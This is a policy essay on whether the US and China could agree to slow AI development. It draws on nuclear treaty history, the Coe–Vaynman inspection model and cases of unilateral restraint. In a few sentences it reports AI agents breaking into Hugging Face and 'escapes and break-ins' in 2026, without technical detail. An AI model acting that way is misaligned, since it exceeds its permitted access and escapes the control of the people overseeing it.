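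Governments also face conflicting pressures at home. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, so a president who agreed to stop might face the consequences long before anyone could see the benefit. But Pew found in February 2026 that 63% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. Companies, like governments, are under pressure not to slow down alone. A law or treaty could solve this problem for them, since each would know that its competitors had to slow down too.

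### How the two sides rate the risk

Trump usually describes AI as a contest. In July 2026 he told reporters, "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period" (Greminger 2026, *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*). This suggests that he values winning highly, but it reveals little about how he rates the danger.

Heads of American AI companies have been more explicit. According to *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called the risk "not zero", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said it is probably non-negligible. Axios reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Altman said he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow development. These executives know the technology well, but they also sell it and are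 still building it.

Xi talks more about control. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, he said that AI must always remain under human control and called for stronger awareness of its risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). In the full keynote speech (Xi, 2026), he asked how people are "to get along with thinking machines". But he also urged countries not to stretch the idea of national security too far, probably a criticism of American chip controls. The speech shows that concern about control is acceptable at the top of Chinese politics, but not that Xi would give up anything to reduce the risk.

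Whether China is racing to build human-level AI is also open to dispute. *Against racing to AGI* cites a 2025 study which found that neither China's public rhetoric nor its investments supported the view that it was. Yet Roussel and colleagues note that the head of Alibaba announced a plan for superintelligence in 2025, with more than $53 billion of investment. Both can be true, since a Chinese company may have more ambitious aims than its government. If China isn't racing yet, an American race could give it a reason to start.

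AI researchers worry more than most politicians, but they disagree widely among themselves. Surveys often find a median estimate of around 5% for the chance that AI causes human extinction. In the 2023 survey mentioned earlier, 38% to 51% of AI researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes about as bad as extinction. These figures do not show how Chinese researchers differ from American ones, or whether either group's views reach the people who would decide on an agreement.

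Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly take the danger seriously, citing President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, the Bletchley summit and the new safety institutes. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and a government can fund an institute without being willing to give up a lead. The escapes and break-ins of 2026 have probably raised estimates of q more than any declaration did, at least among people who work on AI.

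### Where the three positions disagree

Much of the dispute about a treaty is over how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe. McBride and Thierer think the probability is low, while MIRI's researchers think it is high enough to outweigh anything a country could gain from building the technology. Amodei and Lifland disagree about how quickly safety work can reduce the risk, which is why Amodei hopes for more from domestic rules than Lifland does. New evidence about how advanced models behave could change all of their views.

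Other disagreements are about d. Amodei has said he would back a pause if it came with a verifiable global freeze, so he and the treaty's supporters disagree partly about whether anyone could verify one. McBride and Thierer expect inspection to fail, while Plan A expects about 1.5% of chips to escape it. Hendrycks and colleagues would add the threat of sabotage, which lowers the value of cheating but works only if someone detects the cheating.

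Anthropic and Kokotajlo agree about the danger of advanced AI, and both think the winner of the race would gain enormous power. But Anthropic concludes that the United States needs a long lead, while Kokotajlo concludes that almost everyone should want limits. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that even a country with far better AI could not safely invade a rival that has nuclear weapons. If he is right, winning and losing both matter less than many officials assume, and a deal is easier to reach. But leaders act on what they believe, and Trump's remark suggests that he believes winning would be enormously valuable.

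In the worked example, a state never gains by holding while its rival races, however high q is, unless catastrophe is certain. The case for pausing alone therefore depends on at least one reason that the example leaves out: that a short delay would not use up the lead, that safety rules at home would lower the risk, or that China would slow down in response. Better estimates of q, d or the value of winning would help only partly in predicting whether China would slow down.

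## What the history of nuclear treaties shows about the conditions for agreement

The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other deeply, yet between 1963 and 1991 they signed a series of treaties limiting their nuclear weapons. Their first attempt, in 1946, had failed. Comparing that failure with the later treaties gives some idea of when rival powers will limit a dangerous technology, though the cases are few and each has several possible explanations.

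### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, ten months after Hiroshima, the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, the US representative on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, told the other delegates that they faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the US plan's origins and the reasons it failed.

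Baruch started from the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which a group including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer had written for the State Department that spring. The group thought inspectors alone could not prevent cheating, so they wanted a UN agency to own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could help make a bomb. The agency would spread its plants across several countries so that no state would be far ahead if the system broke down. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the report relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment. Baruch added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, barred the great powers from vetoing that punishment in the UN Security Council, and left most mining to private companies.

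Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a rival plan. It would have banned atomic weapons, required existing ones to be destroyed within three months, kept the veto, and let each country punish its own violators. In December ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice ended it.

The two governments disagreed first about the order of the steps. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would go on making bombs and hand them over only at the end. Washington could have learned where the Soviet uranium was and then abandoned the plan. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, the secrecy of its research and the secrecy of its uranium resources. Washington was asking it to reveal both before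 deciding whether to continue with the plan. Gromyko's plan had the opposite fault, since the United States would have had to disarm almost at once.

Baruch argued hardest about the veto, although it was probably the least important issue. The only real sanction against a great power that broke the agreement was war, whatever the voting rule. The Soviet Union still had reason to want a veto, because the United States and its allies had most of the votes at the UN.

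The American monopoly was a bigger obstacle. Many officials in Washington wanted the bomb to make up for their smaller army in Europe, and they expected the United States to be the only country that had it for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and the good uranium to catch up soon. One American war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. After Hiroshima, Stalin had committed to building one, and historians doubt that he would have accepted any kind of international control.

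So a fairer order of steps probably would not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe think it could have succeeded only in very different circumstances, such as rough military parity, less conflict over Europe and Asia, or a Soviet leadership willing to accept second place.

### Asking the trailing state to freeze

MIRI's draft treaty would also require a country to stop while it was behind, but on better terms than the Baruch Plan offered the Soviet Union, which would have had to give up its bomb programme while the United States still had bombs. Under MIRI's treaty, the United States and China would both stop training runs above the same ceiling. Neither country has superintelligence yet, so the freeze would protect China from American superintelligence.

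The freeze would leave American companies with better models and far more compute, so they would restart with a lead if the agreement collapsed. Zaidi and Dafoe describe a "hidden U.S. veto" in the Baruch Plan, because the United States could have abandoned the early stages without losing much. An AI agreement could have the same weakness if the leading state gave up little until late in the process.

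An early count of chips could be a particular problem because the United States does not know exactly how many smuggled chips China has or where they are. Declaring them would reveal one of Beijing's few secrets and could help the United States close the smuggling routes. In MIRI's sketch, both sides share information about their data centres, which is fairer than a survey of one side. The United States could also offer something valuable at that stage, such as looser chip controls, but looser controls would help China catch up if the talks later failed.

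States that are behind sometimes accept unequal limits in exchange for concessions. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan could have three tons of battleships for every five that Britain or the United States had. In return, the other two promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, which left Japan's smaller fleet strong near home. The limits restrained the building of large warships for more than a decade before Japan abandoned them.

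### The treaties from 1963 to 2010

The first American–Soviet limit, the Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It came after an informal pause in testing had broken down. Ten months before the treaty, the Cuban missile crisis had brought the two countries close to war. Finke notes that Kennedy put the chance of the crisis leading to nuclear war at one in three or higher. People in many countries were also worried about radioactive fallout.

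The two governments had discussed banning all tests, but underground explosions are hard to tell from earthquakes at a distance. Washington therefore wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and Moscow would allow no more than three. The treaty left out underground tests, which both governments kept using to develop new warheads. The exemption made the treaty easy to sign, but the treaty did little to slow the arms race. France and China refused to join.

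The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required far more of countries without nuclear weapons than of those that had them. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading, and China's test in 1964 had made this seem more urgent. Countries without the bomb promised never to acquire it and agreed to let international inspectors check their nuclear material. In return, they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate on disarmament. Finke writes that no international body had ever gained this much control through a voluntary agreement, and attributes this to the fear of nuclear war. But most of the countries that signed had no bomb programme to give up, many had a nuclear-armed ally, and India, Pakistan and Israel did not join.

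By 1972 the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in long-range missiles, and satellites could count missile silos. That year the two countries signed SALT I, which froze the number of missile launchers for five years, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each side to two sites for shooting down incoming missiles. The United States wanted to stop the Soviet missile build-up, and the Soviet Union was worried about American defences.

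States can sign the same treaty for different reasons. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three: to disarm, to make war less likely by keeping the balance stable, and to gain an advantage. President Nixon's government pursued several of these at once in the ABM Treaty. The 1972 agreements left the United States and the Soviet Union free to put more warheads on each missile, and the two countries added thousands.

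The INF Treaty of 1987 abolished all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union had aimed new missiles at Western Europe in the late 1970s, and from 1983 the United States placed its own there, despite large protests. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and wanted to spend less on weapons. The Soviet Union destroyed about twice as many missiles as the United States. Satellites could not reliably follow missiles on mobile launchers, so both sides admitted inspectors.

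The United States and the Soviet Union signed START in 1991, as the Cold War ended. It cut their long-range nuclear forces and used both satellites and inspectors to verify compliance. Its successor, New START, took effect in 2011 and limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, according to TRT World's *As New START treaty expires*. By then neither government expected a nuclear war soon, but both wanted to be able to predict what the other would build. Liang and Kimball (2026), in *New START on the Brink*, credit this series of treaties with dramatic cuts in both stockpiles and note that both Republicans and Democrats supported them.

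### What has replaced New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026, and no treaty has replaced it. For the first time in decades, no legally binding limits apply to the American and Russian arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026).

Russia had offered in September 2025 to keep to the main limits for another year, without inspections. Trump said this "sounds like a good idea", but the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that he apparently gave no formal answer before the treaty expired. He then called for a new treaty that would include China. Hours after the old treaty expired, the United States and Russia agreed to reopen high-level military talks that had stopped in 2021 (The Moscow Times' *US and Russia Shrug as Landmark Nuclear Treaty Expires* (2026)).

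When Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they declared that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they set no timetable and announced no negotiations. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) points out that the same three countries, with Britain and France, made a stronger statement about disarmament in 2022. The five countries have held regular nuclear talks since 2010 without any tangible result on arms control.

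China rejects three-way cuts because its arsenal is much smaller. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000 (AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026)). If all three froze their arsenals today, China's would stay at roughly an eighth the size of either rival's. China is in a similar position in AI compute, so it may also refuse a freeze there. But its few hundred warheads already deter an attack, so it can wait on arms control. It may feel less able to wait on AI if it thinks an American superintelligence is close.

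### Why inspection is so hard to agree on

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that rivals rarely agree to limit weapons because inspectors may learn too much. Fear of secret cheating alone does not explain the lack of agreements, because each side could let the other's inspectors look wherever they liked. A deal is possible only if inspections can reveal enough to show that a state is keeping its promise, without revealing so much that its rival can use the information against it.

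Their model has two states, one that might secretly arm and one that watches it. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, the first state will keep its promise if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

- λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period.
- τ is the chance that the other state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. (Once a programme succeeds, everyone finds out.)
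- S is what the two sides together gain from having a deal.
- G is what the cheat gains from success, compared with being caught.
- k is the cost of trying.

Suppose S is 20, G is 60, k is 1 and λ is 0.1. The watching state needs to detect only about 17% of attempts. If secret programmes succeed twice as often, it needs to detect about 44%. If instead success is worth twice as much, it needs to detect half. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a fast route to a decisive weapon requires much closer inspection.

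An arms deal doesn't need inspectors if spies and satellites can detect enough. Otherwise the arming state has to let inspectors in, and what they see may help its rival find targets or build better weapons. If inspection reveals too much, the rival would gain more by using what it has learned than by keeping the deal. The arming state expects this, so it refuses the deal. Coe and Vaynman show that in their model a deal would always be possible if inspection revealed nothing useful to the rival, however tempting it was to cheat.

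Their evidence covers three periods:

- **Iraq, 1991–2003.** Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and inspectors wanted access to palaces where he lived. He had reason to fear them, since the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him.
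- **The 1920s and 1930s.** The great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and which spies could easily count. They failed to limit armies and aircraft, because factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production. Inspectors could have checked, but Britain feared they would discover how low its military stocks were.
- **The Cold War.** An American–Soviet missile freeze failed in 1964, but SALT I succeeded after satellite surveillance improved. The first INF talks failed partly because the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", which its own officials later decided they could not accept either. In the second round, negotiators agreed on narrower inspections, including a sensor at a factory exit that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

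The comparison between warships and aircraft is the most convincing, because the same governments faced both questions in the same years. The Cold War comparisons are harder to interpret because other conditions changed too. The Soviet Union caught up in missiles between 1964 and 1972, so it had less to lose from a freeze, and Gorbachev came to power between the two rounds of INF talks. Coe and Vaynman themselves report that Soviet leaders decided their generals' objections to inspection were more about hiding incompetence than protecting real secrets. A government that dislikes a deal for other reasons can also blame the inspections.

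The argument still applies closely to AI. An inspector checking the size of a training run in a data centre may be close to model weights, algorithms and military work. China is also a more closed society than the United States, and Coe and Vaynman expect closed states to find inspection more threatening. They suggest that a trusted third party could do the inspecting, or that better sensors could make visits unnecessary.

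### Testing five conditions

People who draw lessons from these treaties often suggest that an agreement needs some combination of shared fear, rough parity, a way to check compliance, leaders who can win support at home, and limits that leave each side secure. Historians could dispute several of the judgements in this table, but none of these conditions was enough on its own to produce a treaty.

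| Case | Shared fear | Rough parity | Means of checking | Support at home | Security left intact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | More in the public than among leaders | No | Only by deep inspection | Weak | No | Failed |
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | Strong | No | Yes, from a distance | Yes | Yes | Signed |
| Missile freeze, 1964 | Some | No | Too weak | Untested | Doubtful for Moscow | Failed |
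| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Strong | No | Partly | Mostly | Yes, for most members | Signed |
| SALT I and ABM Treaty, 1972 | Some | Yes | Satellites | Yes | Yes | Signed |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Strong | Yes, overall | Inspectors | Yes | Yes | Signed |
| START, 1991, and New START, 2010 | Low | Yes | Satellites and inspectors | Yes | Yes | Signed |
| Successor to New START, 2026 | Some | Only between the US and Russia | Known methods | Untested | Probably | No negotiations |

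Fear probably helped in 1963, but START and New START came when there was less of it. In 1946 many people were terrified of atomic war, but Stalin does not seem to have been, and American officials worried too little about an arms race. Weisiger, in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, doubts that the false alarms and accidents of the Cold War made governments much more willing to negotiate. Frightened people may also prefer to attack. In the late 1940s several American generals wanted to stop the Soviet bomb by force, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called for threatening war. An AI accident that scares Washington and Beijing could lead to talks, but it could also make each more determined to stop the other.

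Parity mattered in SALT I and START, where the two sides were fixing the size of their forces, but it doesn't guarantee agreement. The United States and Russia have rough parity in nuclear weapons now and still have no treaty limiting them. Parity mattered less in the test ban, since each side was giving up something it could do without. This suggests that a trailing China would accept a ban on a particular dangerous AI practice more easily than a cap that fixed its share of the world's chips.

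Every treaty that limited American and Soviet forces included some way to verify compliance. Countries have signed agreements without one, such as the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union then secretly violated on a huge scale. But good verification methods are not enough to produce a treaty. American and Russian inspectors had decades of experience by 2026, and New START still expired that year.

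Support at home is harder to test, because a treaty binds the United States only if the Senate approves it, so every treaty that took effect had that support. The nearest exception is SALT II, which President Carter signed in 1979 but the Senate never approved. Both governments said they would broadly respect its limits, and did so for several years. A new leader can also make a deal possible, as Gorbachev did. Vaynman argues more generally in a 2026 book that uncertainty caused by political change inside a country can make arms control possible (summarised in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, 2026).

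The condition with the fewest exceptions is that the limits leave each great power secure. The test ban allowed underground tests, SALT I left each side with enough missiles to destroy the other, and the INF Treaty removed only one class of missile. The Baruch Plan would have left the Soviet Union without a bomb and the United States with the knowledge to build more. Under the treaties they did sign, both powers kept the weapons that mattered most to them, but in 1972 they limited missile defence, which also mattered a great deal to both. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) therefore overstates the sceptics' case when it mocks the idea that hostile governments will limit "the capabilities they deem critical to their political goals".

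ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* is more hopeful. It takes SALT as evidence that bitter rivals can cooperate on questions of survival, and the Baruch Plan as evidence that governments hate to give up sovereignty. It calls the loss of power in arms control "largely symbolic" and says AI agreements should make that loss easier to accept. But the Baruch Plan of 1946 would have required far more than a symbolic loss from Stalin, who would have had to give up a real bomb programme and let foreigners survey his uranium. Better wording and ceremony might still help with some governments.

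### How far the comparison with AI holds

Governments limited nuclear weapons after they had built them and seen what they did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whereas treaties on superintelligence would have to stop something that nobody has built or seen. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the ABM Treaty are useful precedents for acting in advance, since the first has arguably kept most countries from ever building a bomb and the second stopped both powers from building nationwide missile defences before they had any. But by then everyone knew what a nuclear weapon could do. The AI break-ins of 2026 are much weaker evidence about superintelligence than Hiroshima was about nuclear war.

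Another difference is that once a country can survive a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker, more warheads add little, so a small violation of SALT or START would hardly have mattered. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which AI would stop giving its owner an advantage. Coe and Vaynman argue that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because the first secret bomb changes the balance far more than the hundred-and-first. A ban on superintelligence is a limit of zero, so by the same reasoning it would need more monitoring than a looser limit. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would deter even a country with far better AI, violating the ban would matter less, but few people who want a treaty are willing to rely on that.

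Private companies also lead AI development, while governments ran the early nuclear programmes. Companies can therefore lobby against limits, and a government's promise has little effect until it passes a law. Business interests also played a part in 1946, when Baruch probably changed the Acheson–Lilienthal plan partly to protect private mining. But private ownership could make inspection easier. Coe and Vaynman expect fewer security problems at civilian sites than at military ones, though that advantage shrinks as AI companies do more work for armed forces.

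The political setting may be more favorable to agreement than it was in 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe wrote in 2021 that today's great powers know more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did then, and that their interests conflict less completely. They also warn that the Baruch Plan is a single case, and that a few chance events could have changed its outcome.

The loss of benefits may be the hardest difference to deal with. In 1946 many people expected atomic energy to provide cheap electricity and new medicines, so the negotiators thought they had something to lose. But countries could later have civilian reactors without the bomb, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty made this part of the bargain. AI is already in use across the economy, and a more capable general model would be useful to both hospitals and armies. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes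 the general problem that governments want to limit military uses of a technology without losing valuable civilian ones.

MIRI's draft would reduce the loss by leaving existing models in use and allowing specialised ones, but its ceiling would still stop harmless general models along with dangerous ones. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the years between the world wars. The great powers could have made a secret mechanised army much easier to detect by banning all motor vehicles, civilian and military, but no government was willing to give up cars and lorries.

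## What followed when governments restrained themselves first

Several Cold War agreements came after one-sided restraint, in which a government limits its own side without a matching promise from its rivals. People who want the United States to be the first to slow its AI developers hope that China would respond as some rivals did then. Four cases give some idea of how often rivals reciprocate and what the government that went first loses when they don't.

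### Nuclear tests, 1958–63

On 31 March 1958, the Soviet Union said it would stop testing nuclear weapons if the United States and Britain did the same. It had just finished a series of tests and the Americans were about to begin one, so Moscow gave up little by making the offer. The offer also put Washington under heavy political pressure, according to the National Security Archive. President Eisenhower first arranged for scientists from both sides to study how to detect tests, then offered to stop for a year from 31 October. Both sides hurried through more tests before stopping. McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, counts seven months from the Soviet offer to a firm moratorium.

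The moratorium covered every kind of test, and weapons designers had no good substitute. Time reported in 1959 that it seriously hindered American research on compact weapons with less fallout. Eisenhower extended it over the objections of the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission. At the end of 1959 he declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to give notice first. For its last 20 months, the moratorium rested on little more than public statements. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that negotiators still could not agree on inspections, partly because Moscow feared they would show how far it had exaggerated its number of usable weapons. France, which had made no promise to stop testing, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

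On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union began a series of more than 40 nuclear tests in two months, including the largest ever. In his televised address *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (White House, 1962), President Kennedy accused it of preparing in secret for many months. According to the diplomatic record in *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, Soviet scientists had obviously worked hard on new designs since 1958, but the heavy build-up in the north had probably begun only in July 1961. Even a government watching closely might have had just two months' warning.

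The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but needed almost eight months, until late April 1962, to restart atmospheric tests. Kennedy said the government had looked into keeping its laboratories ready throughout a moratorium and found it impossible, because top scientists would not concentrate on an experiment that might never take place. He promised never again to offer a moratorium without inspections.

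The damage was real but limited. By Kennedy's count, the Soviet Union had tested 30 weapons of roughly one to five megatons or more, compared with 20 that the United States had tested before the moratorium. He said the new tests had not given Moscow superiority, but that another series might if the West stood still.

Kennedy asked for less in his next attempts. In January 1963 he postponed underground tests in Nevada during treaty talks, but kept the test site ready and ruled out another indefinite halt (Kennedy (1963), in *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*). The talks failed within days, and testing resumed in February.

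In a speech on 10 June, Kennedy promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so", according to the State Department's *328. Editorial Note*. The Soviet Union made no similar promise, but it did not test in the atmosphere either. The two governments agreed on a hotline in less than ten days and finished the Partial Test Ban Treaty in about six weeks. Kennedy had some reason to expect a good reception because his team had consulted the Soviets informally before the speech, according to Russia Matters.

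The new pledge was much easier to keep than the moratorium. Other countries could detect atmospheric tests from a distance, and both powers could go on testing underground. In March 1962 Kennedy had said that American progress would be "stifled" without tests in every environment. By June 1963 the United States had completed its atmospheric series. Engineers later learned to do almost everything underground, according to an essay in The New York Review of Books.

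### Biological weapons, 1969–92

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, and three months later he added toxins, the poisons that living things produce. Over the next three years the United States destroyed its whole stockpile but kept researching defences.

Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* notes that Nixon ended the US biological weapons programme just as it had come to fruition after 25 years of work. But the weapons were of doubtful use to a country with thousands of nuclear weapons. Nixon reportedly told his speechwriter William Safire that the United States would answer a germ attack with a nuclear one. Biological weapons also gave poorer countries a cheap way to threaten richer ones, so the United States stood to gain if everyone gave them up.

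Britain had already proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. The Soviet Union had insisted on including chemical weapons but dropped this demand in March 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides no inspectors. A member that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

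The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and then expanded its programme. From about 1973 it built up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes and factories. Biopreparat and the military laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a breach, but Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

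Soviet scientists doubted that the Americans had stopped. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later said he had believed in a secret American programme until he toured American sites in December 1991. The United States had destroyed its weapons, but without inspections this did little to reassure the people it most needed to convince.

As far as anyone knows, the Soviet Union never used biological weapons in a war, and American nuclear weapons still deterred it from trying. The United States could therefore be deceived for two decades without suffering a disaster. It would have been in much greater danger if biological weapons had been its main deterrent.

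### Short-range nuclear weapons, 1991

The fastest reply to one government's restraint came in 1991 and took eight days. On 27 September, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove such weapons from surface ships and attack submarines. He said he would do this whatever Moscow did, but invited Mikhail Gorbachev to take similar steps. On 5 October, Gorbachev promised to destroy nuclear artillery shells, mines and warheads for short-range missiles, and to take other weapons off ships. Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended these promises in January 1992. Corin reports in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* that the two sides withdrew perhaps 17,000 weapons, the deepest cut in nuclear arsenals up to that time.

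Both governments worried about losing control of these weapons. Soviet hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August, and American officials did not know who had commanded the Soviet arsenal during the attempt. Bush wanted to give Gorbachev a reason to bring scattered weapons back under guard. The Soviet military had already removed them from most of the republics.

Many of the weapons had also lost their military value. A study for General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had recommended scrapping nuclear artillery because it was expensive and unreliable, and because conventional weapons had become more accurate. The Pentagon's policy staff strongly disagreed. The Russian legislator Alexei Arbatov said in 1999 that Moscow had given up weapons it would have scrapped anyway. The United States kept its air-launched weapons, and both countries kept their long-range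 missiles.

Neither side could check the other's pledges, and the terms used in the speeches were never precisely defined. Even the American figures are confusing, because Washington promised to eliminate 850 warheads for one missile but later records showed that it had dismantled 1,170. By 2020 the American government had concluded that Russia no longer felt bound by its promise to eliminate all nuclear warheads for its ground forces.

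Most of the reductions have lasted all the same. The Soviet Union had an estimated 15,000 to 21,700 short-range nuclear weapons in 1991. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates, without much confidence, that Russia had about 1,794 in March 2026. Some of this decline would have happened without the pledges, since the weapons were ageing and Russia was short of money.

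### CFCs, 1978–87

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used these gases in spray cans, refrigerators, foam and solvents. Many consumers stopped buying sprays that contained CFCs, and in March 1978 the United States banned the gases in nearly all spray cans, which had accounted for roughly half of American CFC use. Companies replaced them with hydrocarbons such as butane, which were cheaper, or with simple pumps. The ban did not cover refrigerators, foam or solvents, because companies had no easy substitutes for CFCs in those products.

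Sweden, Norway and Canada adopted similar bans at about the same time. But the European Community, home to the Americans' main competitors, agreed in 1980 only to cap its capacity to produce CFCs and cut their use in sprays by 30%. World production fell for a few years and then rose again as other uses grew.

A binding international limit took nine years. British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, and DuPont, the largest producer, supported international limits in 1986. American producers feared that Congress would restrict them again while their European competitors carried on. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required members to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century. It gave poorer countries ten more years and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Later amendments required a complete phase-out and created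 a fund to help poorer countries pay for it.

Governments report their production and trade, and scientists can check the totals by measuring the atmosphere. Scientists caught cheating this way, but only after several years. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and others then traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after China enforced its ban more strictly.

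### Do governments go first only when it costs them little?

| First step | What it gave up | Value and substitutes | Reply | Could others check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet test halt, March 1958 | All nuclear tests | High, no good substitute | Seven months, then collapse in 1961 | Not small underground tests |
| Kennedy's pledge, June 1963 | Atmospheric tests | Lower once underground tests could replace them | Immediate in practice, treaty text in six weeks | Yes, from a distance |
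| Nixon's renunciation, November 1969 | Biological weapons | Doubtful for a nuclear power | Treaty in 28 months, which Moscow broke | No |
| Bush's withdrawals, September 1991 | Most short-range nuclear weapons | Low for many of them | Eight days | No |
| American aerosol ban, 1978 | CFCs in most spray cans | Low, cheap substitutes | A few countries at once, binding limits in nine years | Yes, slowly |

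The table supports the idea that governments restrain themselves first when what they give up is worth little to them or they have a substitute. The 1958 moratorium is the main exception, and it collapsed. A substitute also makes the rival more likely to reciprocate, because the rival can often use the same substitute, as the Soviet Union did with underground tests.

Concessions that look worthless in hindsight may have seemed valuable at the time. Kennedy described atmospheric tests as essential 15 months before he renounced them, and some Pentagon officials wanted to keep the weapons that Bush withdrew. The value of a concession also depends on timing. In both 1958 and 1963, the power that announced a testing halt first had recently finished a series of tests, so it had less need for another.

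McDonnell reaches a similar conclusion from three early Cold War cases, including the moratorium. He finds that cooperation is more likely to last when neither side expects to gain on the other, leaders think in decades, and cheating is hard to hide. The 1991 withdrawals lasted even though cheating was easy. With thousands of long-range warheads on each side, a few hundred hidden artillery shells would have made little difference.

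### Restraint that nobody answered

These cases are a biased sample, because restraint that a rival ignores usually ends with little notice. People remember Kennedy's speech of June 1963 because a treaty followed, but few remember that he had postponed tests in January.

In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to join him. The Reagan administration refused and tested more than 20 times over the next 18 months, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. The United States stopped making chemical weapons in 1969, but the Soviet Union continued for almost two decades. The United States resumed production in 1987, the year the Soviet Union said it had stopped.

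Russia's offer to keep to New START's limits for another year also failed. Kristensen and colleagues report that an American official rejected it in 2026 and called the treaty a "bad deal". Russia says it will respect the limits for now. The limits constrain Russia little in the short run because its new missiles are behind schedule, but it could eventually raise its number of deployed warheads by up to 60%.

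Nobody has a full list of attempts at unilateral restraint, so the share that succeeded is unknown, but it is probably lower than the famous cases suggest. The successes are also weaker evidence than they seem that going first caused the outcome. Kennedy had sounded out the Soviets, and Bush knew that Gorbachev had his own reasons to secure Soviet weapons. Each might have got much the same result by negotiating, though more slowly.

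### What this means for slowing AI alone

Slowing frontier AI would be a far larger sacrifice than giving up nuclear artillery or CFC sprays, because nothing else would replace a more capable general model. The closest precedents are the two complete halts to nuclear testing. The first ended when the Soviet Union began a surprise series of tests, and the United States ignored the second.

The United States would also have less time to reverse course in AI. It took almost eight months to restart atmospheric nuclear tests, and its lead over China in AI is only about three to nine months. Falling behind on tests was also less dangerous because it still had enough weapons to deter an attack, and it may have no comparable protection in AI.

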